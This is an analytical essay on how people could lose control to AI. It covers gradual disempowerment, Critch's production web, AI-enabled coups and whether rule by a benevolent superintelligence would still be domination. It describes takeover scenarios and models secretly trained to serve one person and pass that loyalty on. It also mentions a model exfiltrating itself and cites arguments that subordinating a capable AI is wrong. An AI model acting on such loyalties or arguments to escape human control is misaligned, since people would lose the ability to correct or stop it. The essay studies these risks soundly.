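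The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines loss of control as the risk that people can no longer reliably steer a model, change it or switch it off. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess this risk and three others: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The chairs of the drafting process wrote in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

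The code's definition fits active loss better than passive loss. If a model copies itself out of secure storage, for example, the company has five days to report it. That deadline needs a starting date, and nobody could name the day the valley's farmers forgot how to work the sluices. The code mentions concentration of power, but only among the examples companies should draw on when looking for further risks.

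People can lose control of a machine without the machine becoming dominant. Suppose a general-purpose AI runs a satellite, and the company that launched it loses the codes for sending it instructions. The satellite keeps taking pictures and adjusting its orbit, and retrieving it would cost more than the company is worth. The AI gives nobody orders, although other operators may have to steer their satellites around this one.

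Machines could also dominate people without any loss of control as the code defines it. Suppose the valley's board can retrain its irrigation machine at any monthly meeting or replace it with a competitor's, but nobody can run the sluices without such a machine. All the machines on sale tell farmers to plant whatever earns the most, and a valley that told its machine to do otherwise couldn't repay its loans. The board can direct, modify and shut down each machine, but the farmers still take orders from a machine, and nobody in the valley can end the arrangement. The bank is arguably in command, but another machine may run the bank, under the same pressure from other banks.

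### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly, partly because people put pressure on them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The more important reason is that these systems need people. A company needs workers and customers, an army needs soldiers, and an ideology needs believers who live long enough to pass it on. If AI can fill all these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people. These forms of pressure will also weaken, since a strike achieves very little when nobody needs the workers.

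The argument doesn't require any machine to seek power. Companies and governments only have to keep choosing whatever works best for them.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and for more than a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee because they earn money from it, and customers can buy it because they earn money from their own work. If AI did most of the work, most of that income would by default no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want.

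Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to expect companies to replace people. A company that insists on human decisions may lose to a faster competitor. Training a human expert takes years, while copying a program takes only computing power. Governments tax and regulate employment much more than AI. People also stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, which makes replacement more likely even before the machines are ready.

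People could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while the share that goes to people falls from 60% to 12%. Their income doubles, from 60 out of 100 to 120 out of 1,000, but they have a much smaller share of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, machine-run companies outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every task, so good wages in the early years wouldn't show that the argument is wrong.

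Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar to happen to culture. A belief that ruins its community often disappears with it, which limits how harmful a lasting ideology can be. But machines that write, recommend and read each other's material could keep an idea alive without human believers. They give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies will now play Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The case is fairly weak evidence for a culture without people, since Sydney spread largely because people found it fascinating.

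States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials, which is partly why governments extended education and the vote. Even a dictator needs police to carry out his orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that no longer needs its citizens to rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and can more easily ignore the public.

The evidence on oil is mixed. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that states that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and didn't find that growing reliance on oil made them more autocratic. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it still is one. However, Norway has still needed its citizens as workers, soldiers and officials, and a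 state run by machines might not need them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state may not correct each other's failings, because influence between them can just as easily do harm. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence politicians and public opinion. A remedy in one area can also create a problem in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can afford food, but they become dependent on a government that no longer needs to tax them.

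People can lose influence without having to take orders, however. A woman who lives on a generous state income and does as she pleases may have little power, but nobody commands her. If she has no other income, the state can command her by attaching conditions to it, such as where she must live or whom she may meet. If machines set those conditions and officials can no longer change them, the machines dominate her. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes dependence on such an income fairly plausible, but the conditions need a further explanation, such as a wish to prevent unrest.

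### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch had described a similar process in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He tells the story in several versions, which together go roughly like this:

1. Companies buy software that recommends business decisions, and managers soon let it manage their staff directly.
2. Companies that don't use the software fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it.
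3. Highly automated companies in construction, materials and similar industries trade more and more with each other, until they can operate without any outside company. Critch calls them the production web.
4. Software and robots replace the workers, who get generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap.
5. Governments can't keep track of what the companies are doing. Countries with strict rules loosen them or lose business to countries with looser ones.
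6. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down. Governments could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.
7. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, until people die out.

People acting together can withdraw the authority they lent the software until step 6, but single companies and countries lose that ability earlier. At step 1, a manager who dislikes the software's advice can ignore it. By step 2, a company that got rid of the software might go bankrupt, so it has little choice, although its government could still restrict every company at once. By step 5, a country that acted alone to restrict the software would lose its industry to others. At step 6, even governments acting together would have to fight people who need the web to survive.

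People could easily miss the last good moment to shut the machines down, because a shutdown gets more expensive before the harm becomes obvious. Suppose a shutdown would cost 1% of everyone's yearly income in the first year, and the cost doubles every year. By the eighth year it would cost 128%, more than everyone earns in a year. If serious harm first appears that year, a shutdown will have seemed unnecessary during the years when people could easily afford it.

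Software replaces managers first in one version of the story and engineers first in another, but the ending is the same. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep going, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Similarly, correcting one company's software wouldn't stop the production web. Grey and Segerie (2025) make the same point in *The AI Risk Spectrum* about what they call systemic risks, which don't require any single AI system to behave badly.

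In the production web, people take more orders near the beginning than at the end. At step 1, software tells employees what to do, as algorithmic management does now, but they can quit. After step 4, the companies hardly need human workers, so they have little reason to direct people, even though people can't live without the companies. Machine dominance would be most likely in between, if the companies still needed people for some manual jobs and people already depended on the companies for food. Otherwise, the machines end up ignoring people, which is no better for people.

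Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of an additional 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. This is his personal judgement rather than the output of a model, and it is far higher than most estimates of this kind.

### Could owners, voters and loyal assistants prevent it?

People wouldn't lose their property just because machines did the work. If people still owned all the AI companies, the profits would go to people, and shareholders could dismiss a board that let its machines ruin the farmland. But Kulveit and colleagues point to Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital doesn't preserve power during rapid growth. The English landed aristocracy, for example, started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations,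 though, so the example is much better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute.

Owners could also fall behind slowly. Suppose some companies effectively own themselves. Their investments and people's investments both earn 10% a year, but the companies reinvest everything while people spend part of their return and grow their wealth by only 7%. After 50 years, people have

1.07⁵⁰ ≈ 29 times as much wealth as before

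but compared with the companies, they have

(1.07 / 1.10)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.25

or a quarter of the position they started with. None of this happens if every company has human owners who can make it pay out its profits. Laws on whether an AI system may own assets could therefore matter a great deal, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting such ownership.

Voters would also keep their legal rights, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that these would become a formality if politicians relied on machines to draft, explain and carry out laws. Their tobacco example partly weakens this concern, since the industry delayed regulation for decades but many governments eventually taxed and restricted cigarettes. However, voters did not depend on the tobacco industry for necessities such as food, as they might depend on machines.

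Machines that faithfully serve their users might make people more powerful. A loyal automated chief executive could tell its board where the company was heading and ask whether that was what the board wanted. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests. But loyal machines don't remove the competition between the people they serve. Suppose two companies each earn 10 if both let people check their machines' decisions, and 6 if both drop the checks. If only one drops them, it earns 12 and the other earns 4. Each company does better by dropping the checks whatever the other does, so both end up with 6. A loyal chief executive may warn its board about this, but the board may still tell it to drop the checks.

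A rule that applies to both companies can solve this problem. With a fine of 3 for dropping the checks, a company earns more by keeping them whatever the other does: 10 rather than 9 if the other keeps them, and 4 rather than 3 if the other drops them. Airlines compete fiercely and still carry pilots, because regulators would ground any airline that didn't. So competition doesn't have to remove oversight, and loyal assistants could help companies and governments negotiate and enforce such rules.

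Kulveit and colleagues reply that the more a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. A country that gives up the benefits of AI may also lose influence to countries that don't. They therefore expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, and think success will depend on international coordination. The pressure to drop human checks depends on how much they slow the work. Anthropic's research agents already spend most of their session time waiting for people, so dropping the checks would be tempting. On a building site, where concrete takes days to set, a human inspector would cause much less delay.

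*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the argument on different grounds. It examines Kulveit and colleagues' account and one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller AI-related harms weaken society until some event makes it collapse. The paper points out that both assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is open to doubt because AI development needs chips, electricity and paying customers, and mass unemployment or political turmoil could disrupt all three. A society in serious trouble might stop developing AI before machines could run things without people.

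The available models and data don't settle the question. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents gradual loss of control as a flow chart, in which AI comes into wide use, displaces people from paid work and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. A flow chart can't show how probable these steps are. According to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, early signs suggest that overall employment may not fall, though demand for beginners in creative professions is declining. Computer Weekly cites a 2024 assessment by the International Monetary Fund that AI will probably worsen inequality unless governments act.

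Such figures come from an economy that still needs people, so they are little help in understanding one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues propose more informative measures, such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the complexity of laws. If these rose for years, people could be losing control even while employment held steady.

### When a few people rule through obedient machines

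A small group could also seize power and use machines to keep it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, examines this danger. Someone who wants to take over a country normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. When hardline Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, which obedient robots would have done, and the coup collapsed within three days.

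Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could secretly train its models to serve one person, and those models could pass the loyalty on when they help train their successors. A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, hack opponents or design weapons. In *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), an interview, Davidson distinguishes military coups from cases where a private group builds its own robot army or an elected leader uses AI to dismantle checks on his power.

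Machines could also make coups harder. If an army trained its robots to refuse unlawful orders, a plotter couldn't bribe or frighten them the way they might a human officer. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to build in these refusals, test models for secret loyalties and share access to the most capable systems among several parties. The refusals would protect a country only if nobody could secretly remove them, so their value would depend largely on who controlled the training.

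Suppose a general takes over a country with 100,000 robots that do whatever he says. If he orders them to end a curfew and they end it, he directs the country, and the robots are part of what Dahl calls the base of his power, as tanks would be. The people can't refuse his orders, leave, or remove him, so he dominates them. The robots don't dominate the people, because the general can still overrule and replace the robots.

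This could change without another coup. After ten years, the general may read only summaries that the machines write and approve only plans that they propose, like the company president in Dahl's example who unknowingly follows his head of sales. To find out who rules, we would have to ask what happens when the general orders something the machines didn't propose. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the machines would end the curfew without his order and a 95% chance that they would end it with one. His power over that decision is 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93, and he is still in charge. If his order raised the chance only to 5%, his power would be 0.03.

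The general would also be unusually easy for his machines to overthrow. He has dismissed the soldiers who could have fought them or switched them off, so he depends entirely on the machines' obedience. A coup that installs a human ruler could therefore make machine dominance more likely, even if nobody involved wanted it.

A scale that rates only the machine would leave out most of this. On the levels that Feng and colleagues propose, robots that wait for the general's approval before every arrest are less autonomous than a robot that patrols a shopping centre by itself. On the Ambers' scale, the general's robots might reach the top level because they command people, but so would identical robots that enforced traffic laws for an elected council. It matters enormously to the public whether the person giving the orders has to win the next election, and we can't learn that by examining the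 robots. The EU's definition of loss of control doesn't capture this difference either, because the general can reliably direct, modify and shut down all his robots.

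## Would rule by a benevolent machine still be domination?

According to republican political theory, rule by a benevolent machine would still be domination if people couldn't hold the machine to account or stop it. The theory explains well why good treatment doesn't make people free. It is less successful at showing that people should always refuse such rule, even in return for protection from a catastrophe.

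Suppose the machine in the irrigation valley is an excellent ruler. It shares out the water fairly, warns the farmers a year before it changes anyone's crop, and usually lets them plant what they like. Harvests have never been better. But the farmers still can't disobey the machine or replace it. Do they still have grounds for complaint?

### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that rule by a benevolent machine is still domination. He is the best-known modern defender of republicanism, a tradition of thought about freedom. Its standard example is a slave with a kind master. The slave chooses his own work and goes where he likes, and the master never stops him. If freedom means that nobody interferes with you, roughly what Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, this slave is free as long as his master stays kind. Pettit thinks he isn't free at all, because everything he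 does depends on his master's permission. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit traces the idea to Roman thought, in which slaves lacked freedom however much latitude their masters gave them.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes Pettit's 1997 definition, by which one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful agent to track other people's interests as those people see them. A slave is therefore unfree even if the master never interferes, while a citizen who pays a tax can remain free if she and others can challenge it and get it repealed. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this idea of liberty to AI and argues that it reveals a kind of unfreedom that Berlin's categories leave out.

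Pettit argues that someone's power to interfere with you makes you less free even if they never use it. As IEET's *Freedom* explains, he thinks it would be absurd if a prisoner could free himself by learning to want only what the warden allows. He finds it just as absurd that a slave could free himself by flattering his master until the master left him alone, since the master, like the warden, would have as much power as before.

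Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that negative liberty can cover these cases if we count probable as well as actual interference. On this view, a slave with a moody master loses a lot of freedom, because the master may well turn on him. But if the irrigation machine had one chance in a million of ever misusing its power, the farmers would lose almost no freedom. Pettit answers, in a passage quoted in *The Veto Variable* (2026), that escaping interference because the powerful "quite like you" differs from being more or less invulnerable to it. The disagreement matters more for machines than for people, because no human master was ever as reliable as the machine in this example.

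### Sparrow's argument

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Robert Sparrow, who also co-wrote the paper on military minotaurs, argues that even lucky pets would be slaves. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are free only if nobody can interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
2. Power over people is arbitrary unless they can contest its use and, if they aren't convinced, stop it.
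3. A superintelligent machine could interfere in people's choices whenever it wanted.
4. People couldn't stop it, because it could outwit their attempts to limit its power.
5. So a superintelligent machine would make people unfree, even if it was friendly.

Sparrow concludes that we have strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence, and that working out how to make it friendly is a distraction.

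He says power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". A government must justify itself in terms its citizens accept, and they must be able to check it if it fails, as a last resort by overthrowing it. The irrigation machine could justify itself by asking every farmer for her opinion before the season starts and answering each complaint. But if the farmers still disagreed, they could not stop it.

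Sparrow also borrows Pettit's "eyeball test" of whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. He expects people to pander to a superintelligence as dogs do to their owners. That seems likely with a moody machine, but the valley's farmers might feel at ease with theirs. They would then pass the test despite being powerless, which is the wrong result by republican standards.

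The argument is weakest where it claims that a superintelligence could interfere at will and that nobody could stop it. Sparrow takes these claims from Bostrom and Yudkowsky without defending them, and Narayanan and Kapoor, among others, would dispute them. But his reasoning doesn't require superintelligence, since the farmers can't stop the irrigation machine either.

### Could a machine be unable to interfere?

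Sparrow thinks a machine that never wanted to harm us would still dominate us, because it could harm us if it wanted to. To avoid this, it would have to be incapable of wanting to harm us. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and he wonders whether a machine with hardwired desires would count as an agent. Hardwiring would also make the machine's idea of our interests permanent, including any mistakes in it.

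In *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), a reply to Sparrow, Morgan Luck points out that most people can't form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Pettit thinks self-restraint doesn't reduce domination, but he makes an exception for inner obstacles that disable a person in the way a deep neurosis does. A machine that was truly unable to take water from a farmer might therefore not dominate her in that respect.

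But the effect of hardwiring depends on who can change it. If the farmers' elected board can, the farmers control the machine's power, and hardwiring adds little. If the machine's manufacturer can, the farmers have a new master. If nobody can, the farmers can never amend the rules they live under, even after the climate changes and the rules start to ruin them.

Fixed rules would still be better than none. The political theorist Frank Lovett argued in his earlier work that publicly known and reliably enforced rules reduce domination even when the people under them had no say. If the machine had to give each farm a published share of the water, a farmer could at least plan her year knowing how much she would get. For Pettit that isn't enough, since the farmer has no control over the rules. Lovett's condition is also hard to meet if only the machine can enforce the rules against itself.

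### Would a vote make it legitimate?

Suppose 80% of the valley votes to give the machine permanent power. The other 20% never agreed, and neither did anyone born later. Even those who voted yes can't take back their vote. A republican would compare them to people who sell themselves into slavery, since people who agree to have a master still have one.

A vote that people can repeat is more promising. Tony Rost, in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), considers a superintelligence with authority over one limited matter, such as checking that states comply with a treaty. Human institutions may suspend or replace it, and they must regularly decide whether to renew its authority. Assuming that the machine at least tries to do its job, Rost tests the arrangement against six requirements and finds structural failures in four. He thinks better institutions could fix some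 of these failures. But he thinks non-domination needs new theory, because reforms such as replacing an official or narrowing a mandate can't remove the gap in ability between people and the machine.

One problem is that people might keep the right to overrule the machine but be unable to use it, like the valley's board. Most people don't follow central banks' decisions, but legislators understand enough to question them and can change the banks' mandate. A superintelligence, by contrast, might be the only one able to tell whether the measures of its success were any good. Rost also expects legislatures to give a successful machine more and more work, each time by a proper vote. If a council transferred a tenth of its remaining powers at every five-yearly renewal, it would have 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its original powers after 50 years.

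Rost probably overstates how much people need to understand. A farmer can see that her field is dry without knowing how the machine forecasts rain, just as a patient can dismiss a surgeon whose operations she couldn't perform. Her judgement is less useful when the harm is slow or hidden, as when the machine drains the groundwater over many years. Whether she can act on her judgement depends mostly on whether anyone can still work the sluices.

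The machine might also influence what people want before they vote. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz raised a similar worry, that someone more powerful could use AI life advisers to manipulate their users. Lang (2025) replies in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* that his design, if honoured, should rule out interference by third parties. A republican would want to know who could make the adviser's owner honour the design. If the adviser is itself the ruler, keeping third parties out doesn't help, and a unanimous vote for it may be like the prisoner's contentment.

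### Does a dominator need a will of its own?

Most republicans think only agents can dominate, and they usually mean beings that act intentionally on beliefs and desires. A drought that ruins a farmer, for example, doesn't dominate her. If the irrigation machine is more like the drought than a master, her complaint must be against the people who installed it.

Some philosophers think systems can dominate too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats algorithmic management in warehouses as a possible case of mastery without a master, since workers usually can't contest the software's decisions. In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas uses Pettit's account to argue that even some innocent-looking AI systems dominate citizens, because citizens' basic liberties increasingly depend on those systems. Pettit and Lovett would normally reply that people dominate others *through* such systems.

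That reply works for warehouse software, which an employer can replace, but less well for the irrigation machine, which pursues its own targets and which nobody can overrule. The farmer's choices still depend on what the machine selects, whether or not it has desires in any deeper sense.

Whether the machine is a person matters more if domination is wrong because it makes people inferior. Niko Kolodny, whose 2023 challenge Pettit takes up in his 2026 paper, thinks much of what people resent about having a master is being beneath another person. A machine that isn't a person may not be anyone's social superior, so obeying it might be less degrading, though just as hard to escape.

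But if the machine has a will that deserves protection, the republican remedy creates another problem. *The Veto Variable* notes that people who can veto a machine's actions at any time, for any reason, have arbitrary power over it. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) argues from Aristotelian ethics that making a highly capable AI inherently subordinate would reduce its chance to flourish. Subordination might also be unsafe, since an obedient machine is easier to nudge into harmful behaviour. The usual republican solution is to put both parties under laws that neither controls, which would require courts strong enough to restrain a superintelligence.

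### What a good singleton could prevent

Bostrom thinks a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. The main argument for a good one is that it could solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. For example, two states in an arms race might both prefer to disarm but not trust each other to go first. A singleton could disarm both and prevent either from rearming.

The benefit could be enormous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has a 0.5% risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe each year, and that a good singleton would cut this to 0.05%. The risk over a century would be

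1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39% without the singleton

1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5% with it

If there is also a probability *q* that the machine only seems good and causes the catastrophe itself, the total risk with the machine is about *q* + 0.05(1 − *q*), which stays below 39% until *q* reaches about 36%. Someone who cared only about avoiding catastrophe should therefore accept a machine with a one-in-three chance of destroying civilisation.

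A republican can object that the calculation leaves out arrangements people could control. If a treaty with inspectors cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, the risk over a century would be about 10%, and the machine would be the safer choice only if *q* was below about 5%. Supporters of Bostrom's view can answer that they would want a singleton precisely because rival states may never agree on such a treaty. The republican case against the machine therefore depends partly on how well people can cooperate without it.

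Sparrow accepts that in some circumstances we should perhaps agree to become AI's pets, but he wants us to see this as a threat and not a promise. This is a considerable concession because it treats the loss of freedom as a harm to weigh against others, rather than a reason to refuse in every case.

### Should we also want God not to exist?

Luck tests Sparrow's argument by applying it to God. An all-powerful and perfectly good being could interfere in our choices whenever it wanted, and we couldn't overthrow it or deal with it as equals. If this is reason enough not to want a friendly superintelligence, it seems to be reason enough not to want God to exist either. People who would like God to exist therefore have to reject one of Sparrow's premises.

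Luck argues that we shouldn't want to be completely free. He imagines two futures in which AI makes humanity rich and decadent, and people decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In the first, the machine can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or subjugates all other sentient life. In the second, the machine stops the attack. The second future is better, although the machine dominates us. Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much freedom as possible while something can still stop us for the right reasons. He compares this power to stop us with the power that parents need over their children, though he doesn't claim that adults are like children.

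A few republicans might agree that they would rather God didn't exist. A better reply is that God is good by definition, whereas a machine's goodness would depend on its engineers, whose work people would have to check. Luck isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator. The example also supports less than it seems to, because stopping one atrocity requires a power to block certain acts, and a machine could have that power without deciding what anyone plants.

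### Acting on what people would want

The strongest attempt to make a machine rule according to our own will is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was, and Yudkowsky calls this informed wish his volition. Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligence act on humanity's volition, which is what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were, and had grown up further together.

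The machine would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. A strong, settled preference of 10% of people might counter a weak and confused preference of 60%, so this isn't a majority vote. The machine would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. The harder a wish would be to explain to us as we are now, the more cautious the machine should be about acting on it. If our wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop or call a programmer rather than guess.

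People's extrapolated wishes may not agree nearly enough. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a forum post, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to be chief with a computer scientist who wants to settle a question about a mathematical game. Yudkowsky can reply that both would probably still refuse to let anyone poison the water, and that a machine that mostly prevents disasters doesn't need them to agree on much else.

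A republican would find this proposal much more attractive than a kind master, because the machine would have no aims apart from ours. But somebody still has to decide what Fred would want, and Fred can't check the answer. If you act on your own interpretation of another person's interests and dismiss theirs, Pettit calls that paternalism and a clear case of domination. Yudkowsky partly agrees, saying that among human beings, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He thinks different precautions apply to machines, because people are bad at working out what others would want and too fond of running other people's lives.

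A machine might well be better at both. Even so, a farmer who says no to barley would have to accept that a wiser version of herself had said yes. A republican would insist that the farmers as they are now have a way to stop the machine, and they would sometimes stop it when it was right.

### Should "dominance" be a judgement?

Philosophers disagree about whether the definition of "domination" should include wrongness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares domination with plagiarism, which we can define as presenting someone else's work as your own. That definition doesn't mention wrongness, but we can still condemn every case. Pettit wants a definition of this kind for domination. Other theorists define domination as the power to wrong people with impunity, so they must decide what is wrong before they can identify domination.

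On a scale of automation, "dominance" should be a purely factual term. Otherwise, two engineers who agreed about everything a machine could do might still place it at different levels because one sided with Sparrow and the other with Luck. An engineer can usually check the facts that matter most to republicans, such as whether people can contest an order or get rid of the machine.

Dominance in this sense also covers different cases from Pettit's domination. A machine that could cut off the valley's water but had never given an order would dominate the farmers in Pettit's sense, as the kind master does, but it would not reach a level that requires commanding others. A scale that recorded only commands would therefore need a separate entry for what a machine could do to people who cannot stop it.
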